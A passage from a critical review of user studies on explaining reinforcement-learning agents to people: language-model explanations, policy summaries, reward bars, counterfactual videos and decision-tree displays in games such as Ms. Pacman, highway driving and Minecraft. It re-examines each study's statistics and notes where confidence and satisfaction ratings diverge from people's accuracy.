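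The agents worked in a grid of 20 rooms, where an engineer cleared rubble and a medic treated victims. In some cases, the engineer explored every room before clearing anything. When one of its moves also fitted a plan to clear rubble immediately, GPT-4 tended to attribute the move to that plan. A human expert checked 20 explanations of such ambiguous moves by the exploring agents. GPT-4 identified the strategy in 90 per cent of them when given the tree path, but in none when given examples of past behaviour. Its wrong explanations described what a sensible rescuer would do, so a reader might believe them.

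Zhang and colleagues then tested 29 university students. Participants watched part of a run and predicted the agent's next action, then read an explanation and predicted again. The explanation was either a language model's account of the tree path, a language model's account based on past behaviour, the tree path written out using a template, or a human expert's account.

Participants predicted significantly better with the language model's account of the tree path than with no explanation, with the account based on past behaviour or with the template. The size of each gain is uncertain because the main text and the appendix assign the same three odds ratios (14.15, 18.14 and 4.01) to different comparisons, though all three are significant in both versions. Some of the gain over no explanation may come from having a second try, but this doesn't affect the comparisons between explanations.

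Accuracy did not differ significantly between the tree-path explanation and the human expert's (p = 0.455). The test rested on only 16 cases where only one of them led to a correct answer, so it can't show that they were equally good.

Participants' preferences did not match how well they predicted. They clearly preferred the expert's explanations to the tree-path accounts, but did not predict significantly better with them. They had no significant preference between the tree-path accounts and those based on past behaviour, but predicted much worse with the latter. In interviews, some participants said they noticed that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but still liked it as much or more, because it could have been true of another agent.

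Participants also marked statements they thought were false. Their marks had no significant relation to the actual errors, but this is weak evidence for Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that people can't reliably detect false content. The odds ratio was 1.62, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.3 to 10, so the study can't rule out that people were fairly good at spotting errors. False statements also had no significant effect on prediction accuracy. One possible reason is that many errors concerned details that didn't affect the next move, rather than the agent's strategy.

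A study outside reinforcement-learning games shows more clearly that explanations can make people much more confident with little gain in accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer to it. They then predicted its answer to a related question, first without and then with GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

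Explanations improved people's accuracy on five of the seven types of follow-up question, but did not improve it on one and slightly lowered it on another. The abstract nevertheless describes the improvement as consistent for both humans and the language models that acted as judges. People did worst on follow-ups that changed a basic assumption of the original question, answering 36 per cent correctly before the explanation and 40 per cent after it. The explanation often didn't mention the condition that had changed.

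Hong and Roth also describe cases in which a persuasive explanation led someone to abandon a correct prediction. In one, GPT-4's explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant inferred that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger, and was wrong. They don't report how often this happened, but such cases would help explain why people became much more confident but hardly more accurate.

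## Showing people what an agent values

An agent learns to pursue whatever earns it reward, so an explanation can help people by showing which outcomes the agent favours. To test this, researchers train several agents in the same environment with different rewards. They show participants explanations of each agent, then ask which of two outcomes it favours.

Two papers used a driving simulator in which a car on a busy highway earns points for driving in the right-hand lane, changing lanes and going fast. Three agents appear in both.

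| Agent | Right lane | Changing lanes | High speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good Citizen" | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| "Fast and Furious" | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| "Dazed and Confused" | 5 | 8 | 1 |

Any agent that crashed lost 3 points, and its run ended. Someone who understands the first agent should say that it prefers the right lane to high speed. The researchers can check this answer against the rewards they set, although a trained agent doesn't always favour the outcome with the highest reward.

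### Choosing which moments to show

*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) chooses clips for a policy summary by ranking moments on the gap between the agent's best and worst Q-values. The algorithm updates the summary as the agent plays.

Suppose a driving agent meets three situations, in this order, and the summary has room for two clips. The Q-values are invented.

| Situation | Change lanes | Hold speed | Accelerate | Best − worst |
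|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 20 | 19 | 18 | 2 |
| Slow car just ahead | 17 | 16 | −3 | 20 |
| Space in the right lane closing | 19 | 12 | 11 | 8 |

The algorithm first adds the empty road and the slow car, which fills the summary. It then compares the closing space's score of 8 with the lowest score in the summary, the empty road's 2, and replaces the empty road with the closing space.

If a second slow car then appeared with a score of 18, HIGHLIGHTS would drop the closing space and show two near-collisions. The variant HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares a new situation with the most similar one already in the summary. It would compare the second slow car with the first, which scored 20, so it would leave out the second car and keep the closing space.

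The ranking also depends on the formula. If the score were the gap between the best and second-best actions, the slow car would score 1, because two of the three actions are safe. The closing space would rank first, with a score of 7.

Amir and Amir tested their summaries on three Ms. Pacman agents that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Each summary had five 40-step clips. Participants watched summaries of two agents and chose one to play on their behalf, earning 10 cents whenever they picked the better player.

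In the first experiment, 40 people saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries, summaries of random moments, and summaries of the agent's first moments. Their odds of choosing correctly were 2.4 times higher with HIGHLIGHTS than with random moments and 12 times higher than with first moments. The first moments were especially misleading when people compared the weakest agent with the strongest, perhaps because the strongest took more risks early on. In the second experiment, with 48 people, the odds compared with random moments were 3.1 times higher with HIGHLIGHTS and 5.2 times higher with its variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clearly beat HIGHLIGHTS only when people compared the two weakest agents, the hardest pair to tell apart.

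People were not reliably more confident when they were more accurate. When the first group compared the two strongest agents, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random moments but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people don't know what a short summary has left out. They also warn that the algorithm relies on the agent's own Q-values, so a poorly trained agent may give low scores to moments that a person would consider important.

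### Adding reward bars

People can recognise which agent plays better without knowing what it is trying to do. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* directly tested people's knowledge of agents' preferences. Participants compared pairs of outcomes, such as eating power pills and eating normal pills, and said which the agent prioritised or whether it was indifferent.

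The researchers ran one experiment with 127 people and four driving agents, and another with 159 people and three Ms. Pacman agents. They assigned each person to one of four groups. Two groups saw moments selected by HIGHLIGHTS or its variant, and two saw random moments. Within each pair, one group watched short videos and the other saw still images with reward bars.

| Comparison of accuracy | Driving | Ms. Pacman |
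|---|---|---|
| Bars better than videos, random moments | p = 0.014 | p < 0.001 |
| Bars better than videos, selected moments | p = 0.018 | p < 0.001 |
| Selected moments better than random, videos | Not significant | p = 0.002 |
| Selected moments better than random, bars | Not significant | Not significant |

Reward bars therefore accounted for most of the gain. Choosing which moments to show helped only in Ms. Pacman when people had no bars. The researchers suggest that the driving agents' behaviour may not have varied enough for the choice of moments to matter. Another possible reason is that HIGHLIGHTS favours moments when a crash is likely, and all the agents had reason to avoid crashes.

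The researchers also describe two cases in which selected moments and bars seemed to work well together. In one, the fast-driving agent earned 8 points for speed and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw bars with selected moments identified this preference 55 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for people who saw bars with random moments. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 41 to 69 and 34 to 54, overlap widely.

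The other case was a Ms. Pacman agent that slightly preferred blue ghosts to normal pills. People who saw selected moments identified this preference 31 per cent of the time with bars and 30 per cent without, while the other two groups scored 20 and 12 per cent. Random guessing among the three answers would score 33 per cent, so no group showed any sign of recognising the preference.

The Ms. Pacman test may also have favoured reward bars, as the researchers acknowledge. One agent earned 1 point for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and at least 20 for a blue ghost, yet it concentrated on normal pills because the maze contained so many. The researchers couldn't infer the agents' preferences from the rewards, so they observed each agent's actions and Q-values over several games. Reward bars display Q-values, so people shown the bars could see some of the evidence the researchers had used to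 decide the correct answers.

Participants' satisfaction ratings did not reflect the difference in accuracy. In the driving experiment, they were similar in all four groups. In the Ms. Pacman experiment, they averaged 5.34 to 5.39 out of 7 in three groups, including the one that watched selected videos without bars, and 4.93 for random videos.

### Showing two possible futures

Reward bars show how much reward the agent expects from an action, but not what would happen on the road. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) introduces COViz, a method that shows the outcome in a video. At a chosen moment, a simulated copy of the car takes the agent's second-best action, and the agent's policy then controls it for the rest of a seven-step clip. In the video, a green car follows the route the agent chose, while a red rectangle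 starts around it and moves away to show where the other action would have led.

Amitai and colleagues first tried choosing moments by the gap between Q-values, as HIGHLIGHTS does. At those moments, the car tended to return to its original route after one different move, so the two futures looked almost identical. They instead scored each moment by how much the futures differed in value at the end of the clip:

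importance = |V(end of actual route) − V(end of alternative route)|

V is the total reward the agent expects from that point on. If the actual route ends in a position worth 40 points and the alternative ends in one worth 31, the moment scores 9.

In the first study, 115 people each saw one type of explanation for all three driving agents. In the second, 49 people saw a different type for each agent, and they always saw the combination of COViz and reward bars last. Participants saw four moments per agent and could look back at them while answering questions about the agent's preferences.

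| Explanation | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 31% | Not tested |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

In both studies, people scored significantly higher with the combination than with either explanation alone, and scores with COViz and reward bars did not differ significantly. People in the second study had practised on two agents before they saw the combination, which could have raised their scores, but people in the first study scored almost the same with it without that practice.

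It is less clear how much people learned from either explanation alone. The paper's example question is whether the car cares more about "high-speed or lane change". If those were the only possible answers, guessing would score 50 per cent, and only people given both explanations together scored higher. If people could also answer "indifferent", as in the earlier driving experiment, guessing would score 33 per cent. Amitai and colleagues describe each explanation alone as better than random, which is consistent only with the 33 per cent figure.

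The combination also included reward bars for the agent's second-best action, while people who saw only reward bars saw them just for the action the agent chose. The extra bars let people compare the agent's expectations for the two actions directly, so some or all of the gain may have come from them and not from the video. Testing both sets of bars without the video would have shown whether it did.

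Satisfaction did not differ significantly between groups in either study. In the first, the group that saw only the summary was the least accurate but gave the highest average rating, 5.4 out of 7. The group that saw the combination gave it 5.29. In the second study, people ranked the three explanations. They answered most accurately with the combination, but 53 per cent ranked it last and 57 per cent ranked COViz first. One participant called the combination "too confusing". If people can choose which explanation to use, many may avoid the one that helps them most.

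### Summaries written by a language model

People who watch clips have to work out the pattern in an agent's behavior themselves. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) had a language model describe the pattern in words. They recorded 50 runs of each agent in small grid worlds and used software to turn every observation and action into a sentence. GPT-4 Turbo wrote ten summaries from these records. The researchers kept one that was neither the most typical nor the most unusual, because the typical summaries tended to be general and the unusual ones too specific.

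To check a language model's summaries of six agents, six graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning watched videos of the agents and wrote their own accounts. The summaries covered 81 per cent of the points the students had made, with half credit for partial matches. The students confirmed 82 per cent of the points in the summaries. All three students who checked one of the summaries rejected its statement that the agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles".

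Admoni and colleagues then compared the text summaries with HIGHLIGHTS videos in a study of 192 people. The agents had to find a key and unlock a door. One could see everything in front of it, one could see only a 3-by-3 area, and one acted at random. After watching a two-minute video of an agent, participants rated both types of summary. They rated the text summaries higher on every measure, and 75.5 per cent thought the text was better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour.

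Participants also took a test in which they read or watched a summary and picked the matching agent from three short videos. They did better than chance with both types of summary. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two types for any of the three agents, and the estimated differences didn't all favour the same type. The abstract says the text summaries "match or surpass" the video summaries, but the test results give no good evidence that they surpass them. For the short-sighted agent, people who read the text were significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate.

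Some participants liked the text because it explained why the agent acted as it did. One wrote that the summary explained turns that looked random in the video. But the language model had only records of the agent's observations, actions and rewards, and no access to the network that made the decisions, so any reasons it gave were inferred from behaviour. Such inferences can be plausible but wrong, as Zhang and colleagues found with explanations of single moves.

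### From preferences to predictions

Experiments with reward bars and COViz show that people can learn to recognise which of two outcomes an agent favours. As in the tank game, knowing this isn't enough to predict the agent's next move, which also depends on how strong each preference is.

Suppose two driving agents both prefer the right lane to changing lanes. The first earns 8 points for each step in the right lane and 3 for each lane change. Staying in the right lane for two steps earns it 16. Moving left and back earns it 3 for the first change and 3 + 8 for the second, which ends in the right lane. That totals 14, so the agent stays. The second agent earns 5 points for the right lane and 4 for a lane change. Staying earns it 10, but moving left and back earns 4 + 4 + 5 = 13, so it weaves between lanes. A person who knew only the order of their preferences would expect both agents to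 behave the same way.

Knowing the exact rewards would help, and researchers can sometimes tell people what they are. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) compared many ways of explaining rewards, using rewards that ranged from simple to many-featured. Direct information about the reward worked well at every level of complexity. However, people reported a higher workload when they received all or nearly all of the information, and they understood rewards with more features less well.

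Abstractions of the reward were the next most effective, and in complex settings they also reduced workload and received better ratings. For the first driving agent in the table, direct information would be the figures 8, 3 and 1, while an abstraction might say that the agent's reward depends mainly on its lane.

Neither the reward-bar experiments nor the COViz studies included a group that just read the reward values. In the driving simulator, such a group could probably have answered most of the questions. In Ms. Pacman, the values would have been misleading, because the agent that concentrated on normal pills earned far more for each ghost than for each pill. People also needed to know what that agent had learned to do.

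*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) tested whether people who had worked out a robot's rewards from examples could predict its route. The study used two robots in small grid worlds. One was a taxi that delivered a package. It lost a point for every action and more for crossing mud, and it gained points at recharge stations. The other robot could pick up a skateboard to lose fewer points per move. Narayan replaced the mud and other features with coloured shapes so that participants had to learn what each shape was worth from the robot's behaviour.

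The 39 participants watched demonstrations of the best routes, then practised on new maps and saw corrections when they were wrong. During practice, one group only predicted the route. Another also explained its predictions. The third was given a wrong route, explained the mistake, and then gave and explained the correct route. Narayan based the wrong routes on common mistakes from an earlier study, such as cutting through mud because it seemed to carry a smaller penalty than two extra moves.

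Everyone then predicted routes on unseen maps, and 30 people returned for another test 24 to 36 hours later. Narayan counted the optimal routes and measured "regret", the reward lost by following the participant's route instead of the best one. For example, if driving through mud loses 3 points and avoiding it takes two extra moves that lose 1 point each, someone who sends the taxi through the mud has a regret of 1. Regret therefore distinguishes routes that are almost optimal for the robot from routes that are much worse.

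The three groups did not differ significantly on either measure in either test. Between the two tests, the average number of optimal routes fell in the group that only predicted and rose in the other two, but the difference between these changes was not significant (p = 0.590). The thesis's abstract nevertheless says that wrong examples and written explanations improve retention. Dropout could have affected the trend, since five of the 13 people who had explained only their predictions did not return, compared with two in each of the other groups. Narayan estimates that a study would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40, to detect such effects.

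Of the 25 people who explained in writing how they made predictions from the examples, 15 reasoned mostly about rewards and costs, such as judging that a recharge station was too far away to be worth visiting. They generally predicted better than people who copied earlier demonstrations or restated the goal. But at most four people used each of the other styles of reasoning, and those who found the task easier may have been better at putting its trade-offs into words.

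## Identifying an agent's goal in Ms. Pacman

Towers and colleagues asked people which of four goals a Ms. Pacman agent was pursuing, whereas the studies with reward bars asked which of two outcomes an agent preferred. They also recorded how confident people were in each answer, so the results show how often people were confident in a wrong answer after seeing an explanation.

### Four agents and four explanations

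In Ms. Pacman, the player eats dots in a maze and loses a life on touching a ghost. Eating an energy pill turns the ghosts blue for a while, and the player can then eat them. The researchers trained one agent on each of these rewards:

| Goal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot |
| Eat pills and ghosts | +1 for each energy pill or blue ghost |
| Survive | +0.5 for each time step alive |
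| Lose a life | −0.5 for each time step alive |

No sensible player would try to lose a life. The researchers included this goal because a developer also needs explanations that reveal irrational behaviour.

Participants saw a screen from the game with an explanation of one agent's decision, and chose which of the four goals the agent had. Some explanations were videos of what the agent had done in a similar situation. Software finds such a situation by compressing the agent's internal activity on each of 40,000 recorded screens into 16 numbers and looking for a close match (described in a longer account of the experiment, Towers, 2025, *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*).

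Two other explanations were a saliency map for the agent's next move, made with the method from *Explain Your Move*, and a text that only named the move. The fourth, a reward forecast, charted the reward the agent expected at each of the next 40 time steps, and a sentence written by the language model GPT-4o described the pattern in the chart.

The forecast comes from *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs Through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, by Towers, Du and colleagues. An ordinary Q-value is a single total, so it doesn't show when the agent expects each reward. In this method, the network outputs the terms of that total (E[r₀], γE[r₁], γ²E[r₂] and so on) separately. The first output learns from the reward the agent actually receives. Each later output learns from the preceding output's forecast at the next time step, when the same reward is one step closer. In the paper's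 example, a drone can collect four one-point rewards on one path or a single four-point reward at the end of another. With γ = 0.95, the forecasts are 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81 for the first path and 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26 for the second. The drone takes the first path because its rewards arrive sooner.

The 100 participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for surveys. Each saw all four types of explanation in random order and answered four questions with each type. The researchers used 20 screens and explained every agent's decision on every screen, which gave 320 different questions, each answered five times. Each screen appeared equally often with each agent, so nobody could work out the goal from the screen alone. Guessing or always giving the same answer would score 25 per cent, so the lack of a group without explanations matters less here than in most studies.

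### Which goals people recognised

The table shows the number of correct answers for each agent, out of about 100, and the overall accuracy.

| Explanation | Eat dots | Pills and ghosts | Survive | Lose a life | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 41 | 69 | 58 | 45 | 53.0% |
| Reward forecast | 31 | 31 | 27 | 51 | 34.9% |
| Next-action text | 25 | 18 | 46 | 26 | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 27 | 21 | 27 | 16 | 22.5% |

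Only the video helped people recognise all four goals, but they still confused goals that lead to similar behaviour. After watching the dot-eating agent, 46 people said its goal was pills and ghosts, and 41 gave the right answer. The score of 69 for pills and ghosts overstates how well people recognised that goal, because they chose that answer 153 times with the video and were right only 45 per cent of the time.

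The reward forecast worked mainly for the agent that was trying to lose a life. Only this agent had negative rewards, so people could identify it from the sign alone. To tell the other three apart, they had to connect the size and timing of the rewards with each goal. For example, dots bring a reward every two or three steps, while pills and ghosts bring one every 20 to 30. Participants apparently couldn't make this connection. When the agent had one of these three goals and participants chose one of them, they were right 32 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing.

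People who read the next-action text did best on the surviving agent, but mostly because they chose "survive" often, in 144 of 400 cases. If those choices had been unrelated to the agent, about 36 of the 100 answers for the surviving agent would still have been correct. The actual number was 46.

With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every agent. Most of the margins are small enough to be due to chance, but the result for the losing agent is clearer, since 37 people thought its goal was to eat dots and only 16 were right. Towers and colleagues suggest that the features people consider relevant to a goal differ from those neural networks rely on.

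Knowledge of AI didn't help. The 39 participants with some experience of AI averaged 33.0 per cent over all the questions, and the others averaged 36.2 per cent.

### Confident and wrong

Participants were confident or very confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers. They got 38 per cent of those right and 31 per cent of the rest, so their confidence was only a slight guide to their accuracy. After each set of four questions, they also rated, from 1 to 5, how easy it had been to identify the goals and how well the explanation had helped them understand.

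| Explanation | Confident answers | Correct when confident | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 68% | 57% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 45% | 37% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next-action text | 55% | 28% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 47% | 24% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

With the video, accuracy rose with confidence, from 31 per cent for "unconfident" answers to 60 per cent for "very confident" ones, excluding five "very unconfident" answers. With the next-action text, very confident answers were less accurate than the others, at 21 per cent, but there were only 48 of them, ten of them correct, and the gap could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.2). Accuracy with this text barely changed across the three middle confidence levels (28.6, 28.7 and 29.7 per cent), although Towers and colleagues describe it as falling with each step up in confidence. The data support the weaker claim that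 confidence was no guide to accuracy with this text.

Participants did not learn during the survey whether their answers were right, so they had no way to discover that an explanation was misleading them. Their accuracy was about the same on the last question as on the first, although they answered the last in half the time. A developer who could check each conclusion against the agent's behaviour might soon become less confident.

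### Can ratings show whether an explanation works?

Towers and colleagues conclude that self-reports cannot show whether an explanation is effective, but their own results are more mixed. Of the four explanations, the video had both the highest accuracy and the highest average on every rating, so a researcher who chose by ratings alone would have picked the most accurate one.

Ratings and accuracy differ further down the ranking. People rated the next-action text almost as highly as the video for understanding (3.50 against 3.56), although they were about half as accurate with it. They rated the reward forecast lowest, although it came second for accuracy. It came second only because of the losing agent, since people scored 30 per cent with both the forecast and the next-action text for the other three. They may have had good reason to dislike a chart that was little help with most of the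 agents.

For every method except the video, the researchers found little or no link between a person's ratings and accuracy. Across all the questions, the correlation between a person's average confidence and accuracy was only 0.159. But each method had only four questions, so luck had a large effect on scores, and someone guessing would have about a one in four chance of getting at least two right. Even over all 16 questions, if the 100 participants had been equally able, luck alone would probably have spread their scores from about one to ten. The actual scores ran from one to nine. With so little sign of real differences in ability, a strong correlation was unlikely however well people judged their own understanding.

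Careless answers would weaken the correlation too. The survey tested comprehension at the start and before each type of explanation, but had no other attention checks. Most people spent three to six minutes on the 16 questions, and Towers suspects that some picked answers at random. Almost everyone who took more than eight minutes scored above 35 per cent. The researchers say they would add questions and attention checks if they repeated the survey. Participants could also have mistaken a clumsy move by the agent whose goal was to survive for an attempt to lose a life.

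The task favoured explanations that show what the agent will do in the future. An agent's goal becomes visible over many moves. The video and the forecast cover many moves, but the saliency map and the next-action text cover only one. On nine of the 20 screens, agents with different goals had the same best move, so people could not tell them apart from the text. A saliency map that scores low on this task may still help people find out what an agent looks at. Towers also helped develop both of the leading methods. The study had no group that simply watched the agent play on from the same screen, and such a group might have done as well as the people who saw the video.

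An earlier experiment found that ratings and accuracy agreed. Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, trained one agent to eat food in a small Pacman game and another to hunt the ghost. Their method groups situations that the agent tends to move between, then highlights those the agent passes through to reach another group, such as the doorway out of a room. They compared these highlights with rules from a decision tree. The 32 people whose answers they kept identified the agent significantly more accurately with the highlights (p = 0.01) and also rated them higher. They answered "unclear" less than 5 per cent of the time with the highlights and over 25 per cent with the rules. People may notice when an explanation is almost useless to them, but still overrate an equally uninformative one if it is a clear sentence.

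Research on explainable AI more generally also gives reason for caution about ratings. Shymanski and colleagues found that people were equally satisfied with useful and empty explanations, although only the useful ones improved their scores. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people's ratings on five questions correlated strongly with each other (0.65 to 0.83) but at most weakly (0.24 or less) with how well people predicted the system. Researchers still treat ratings as evidence that an explanation works. *CausalXRL*, for example, takes the eight experts' high ratings as a sign that they found the local graphs "highly effective".

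### Judging priorities from altered images

Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) found in *GANterfactual-RL* that people learned from an explanation they didn't much like, which is almost the reverse of the next-action result. Their method alters a game screen just enough that the agent should choose a different move. For example, if Pacman doesn't take the shortest path to a pill but would if a ghost were removed, the agent was probably avoiding the ghost.

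To make these pictures, the researchers sort recorded screens by the move the agent chose in each. They then train an image generator to turn a screen from one group into a screen from another. Training rewards the generator when the new screen looks real, when it resembles screens where the agent makes the desired move, and when the generator can turn it back into the original. The last requirement discourages changes unrelated to the move.

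The generator often fails. When the researchers showed the altered screens to their three Pacman agents, the agents made the intended move only 46 to 59 per cent of the time. With the only earlier method, they did so 20 to 28 per cent of the time. So about half of the new screens, and most of the earlier ones, misrepresented what would change the agent's move.

In the user study, 81 people from Mechanical Turk judged three agents. One agent valued blue ghosts most, another valued power pills, and the third valued avoiding ghosts. For each agent, participants saw five screens with the agent's moves and chose up to two objects that mattered most to its strategy. They earned a point for each agent if they chose the right object and no wrong ones.

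| Group | People | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original screens only | 30 | 0.80 |
| Earlier method | 28 | 1.18 |
| GANterfactual-RL | 23 | 1.65 |

People who saw the new pictures scored significantly higher than those who saw only the original screens (p = 0.001) and those who saw pictures from the earlier method (p = 0.038). The researchers recruited 30 people per group and removed anyone who never looked at the altered pictures. This rule could not apply to the group that saw only the original screens, so it may have left more diligent people in the other two groups. That may have enlarged the gain over the original screens.

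Huber and colleagues report that the new pictures did not increase satisfaction. They tested only for an increase and got a p-value of 0.996. A test for a decrease would have given about 0.004, so people were probably less satisfied with the pictures than with no explanation. Some complained about visual glitches. The study did not measure confidence, although Towers and colleagues cite it as another case of poor performance despite high confidence. It measured satisfaction, and the group with the best scores was not the most satisfied.

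Knowing an agent's priorities did not help participants choose an agent for a job. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they judged which of two agents would score more points or survive longer. Huber and colleagues think people assumed that an agent that lives longer will also score more. But the agent that avoided ghosts survived for 6,490 steps on average and scored 944 points, while the one that hunted blue ghosts survived for 708 steps and scored 2,036.

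## A Minecraft teammate that shows its status or its decision tree

In most of the experiments so far, participants watched an agent and answered questions about it, with time to think. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) had people build a house in Minecraft as fast as they could, with an agent's help. They also tested how much a separate group of observers learned about the agent from the same explanations. The explanation that observers learned the most from did not help people build faster.

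### The house and the assistant

The person and the assistant shared a 61-by-61 grid with wood, stone, a crafting table and a chest. The house had four levels and nearly 90 parts. The assistant could chop wood, mine stone, and craft planks, sticks and tools, but only the person could build. The person could also gather materials, so they had to decide which jobs to leave to the assistant. After each job, the assistant put its surplus in the chest. It had information about the person's location, supplies and approximate activity. The person could see the assistant's view of the game in a corner of the screen, but the two could not exchange messages.

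The assistant used two small decision trees. It used the first to infer what the person was doing, such as building or chopping wood. It used the second to choose its own next job, based on that inference and facts such as the amount of wood in the chest. Each tree had two levels of questions and four possible outcomes, and the second changed as the house progressed.

In an invented example of the second tree, when the person is chopping wood, the assistant mines cobblestone, or crafts a pickaxe if it doesn't have one. When the person is doing something else, the assistant chops birch if the chest holds fewer than four pieces of wood and crafts planks if it holds more.

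The study compared three conditions. With no explanation, people had only the two views of the game. With the status explanation, they also saw a short phrase naming the tree's current outcome, such as "Mine Cobblestone". With the decision-tree explanation, they saw the whole tree with the current path highlighted. Someone reading the invented tree could work out, as they couldn't from the status message, that the assistant will turn to birch if they stop chopping while the chest is nearly empty.

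### What observers knew about the assistant

Situational awareness is a person's knowledge of what is happening around them, what it means and what will happen next. Researchers often measure it by stopping a simulation, hiding the display and asking factual questions. Paleja and colleagues did this with 48 people, who watched about ten minutes of play in each of the three conditions, in random order. Every two minutes, they answered three multiple-choice questions on each of these three levels of awareness.

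| Level | Example of a question | Explanations that raised scores |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | How much wood is in the chest? | Neither |
| Comprehension | Does the robot consider the wood in the chest when it decides? | Both, the tree more than the status message |
| Projection | What will the robot do after its current action? | The tree |

People scored higher on comprehension with the status message than with no explanation (p < 0.05), and higher still with the decision tree (p < 0.001 against no explanation, p < 0.05 against the status message). On projection, only the tree and no explanation differed significantly (p < 0.05). The analysis used one score per person in each condition.

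The paper charts the average scores but doesn't give the numbers. The published test statistic for projection implies that the type of explanation had a modest effect, accounting for about 8 per cent of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between people.

The comprehension questions favoured the tree because they were all true-or-false statements about which jobs the assistant could choose and which facts it considered, and the tree displayed both. A high score therefore shows that people had read and remembered the tree. The projection questions are a better test because people had to apply the tree, for example to work out what would make the assistant mine cobblestone.

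Neither explanation helped with perception. Paleja and colleagues attribute this to the two views of the game, which already showed enough. The choice of questions may also have mattered, since ten of the twelve perception questions were about quantities of materials, which the status message didn't give.

### How fast people built

Another 30 people, aged 18 to 23, took part in the building experiment. All had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. They first built the house alone while the assistant stood still. They then built it three more times with the assistant, once in each condition, in random order. The researchers told them they were working with three different agents, although all three ran the same program. Half saw explanations of both trees, and the other half saw only explanations of the tree that chose the assistant's job.

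Paleja and colleagues found that the solo building times fell into two clusters. They called the 17 faster people experts and the 13 slower people novices.

| Group | Comparison | Building time |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | Status message against no explanation | Shorter with the status message (p < 0.05) |
| Novices | Decision tree against no explanation | No significant benefit |
| Novices | Status message against decision tree | Shorter with the status message (p < 0.05) |
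| Experts | Either explanation against none | Longer with an explanation (p < 0.05) |
| Experts | Both trees explained against one | Longer with both (p < 0.05) |

The comparison between experts with and without explanations groups those who saw the status message with those who saw the decision tree. It doesn't show that a short status message slowed experts down, because the tree could have caused most of the delay. The paper doesn't report average building times, so readers can't tell whether explanations changed them by seconds or minutes.

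The paper's abstract says that novices benefited from greater situational awareness, but Paleja and colleagues did not measure the builders' awareness. They had tested awareness separately, in observers, so that the questions would not interrupt the building. Those observers understood the assistant best with the decision tree. If awareness were all that mattered, novices should have built at least as fast with the tree as with the status message, but they were significantly slower with the tree.

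### Did explanations distract the experts?

Paleja and colleagues suggest that for experts, the effort of reading an explanation outweighed its benefit. An experienced player might already expect a helpful assistant to fetch whatever is running low, and so learn little from a short status phrase. The same phrase might be enough for a novice to decide whether to fetch more stone or keep building, while a decision tree would take too long to read while working.

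Experts who saw both trees explained took longer to build, which fits this account because they had more to read. But that comparison was between two separate groups totaling only 17 people, and one group may have had faster players.

Participants rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index after each build, and the ratings did not differ significantly between conditions, which counts against this interpretation. The study did not record where people looked. Experts might also have lost time trying to steer the assistant, since the explanations of the first tree showed them that their own activity affected its choices. Recording where people looked and when they changed activity would help separate these possibilities.

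If attention is the problem, one remedy is to explain the agent's behaviour after the game. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this, which lets people revisit and analyse an episode of Minecraft.

### When the researchers divided the groups

The researchers measured solo building times before anyone worked with the assistant, so the explanations could not have affected who counted as an expert. It would have been a serious error to label people by how well they did with the explanations and then report that the explanations affected the two groups differently.

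However, Paleja and colleagues decided to divide people by skill while analysing the data, after noticing that people who built faster alone also built faster with the assistant. They then looked for clusters in the solo times. Researchers who can choose whether and where to divide a sample have more chances to find a significant result. The paper gives no overall effect of explanations on building time across the 30 people, and no direct test of whether the effect differed between novices and experts.

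The groups are also small. Participants built the same house four times, and the novices in particular probably got faster with practice. Random ordering should spread this benefit across the conditions, but 13 people cannot divide evenly among the six possible orders. If more of the novices happened to get the status message in a later build, practice would account for some of their gain.

The published statistics correspond to p-values of about 0.02 for the overall difference among novices and 0.04 for the experts' comparison, close enough to 0.05 that such problems could make the results non-significant. The skill effect is therefore a plausible hypothesis that needs another experiment, with the line between novices and experts fixed in advance. It should also include real beginners, because everyone in this study, including the "novices", already knew the game.

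### Ratings of three identical assistants

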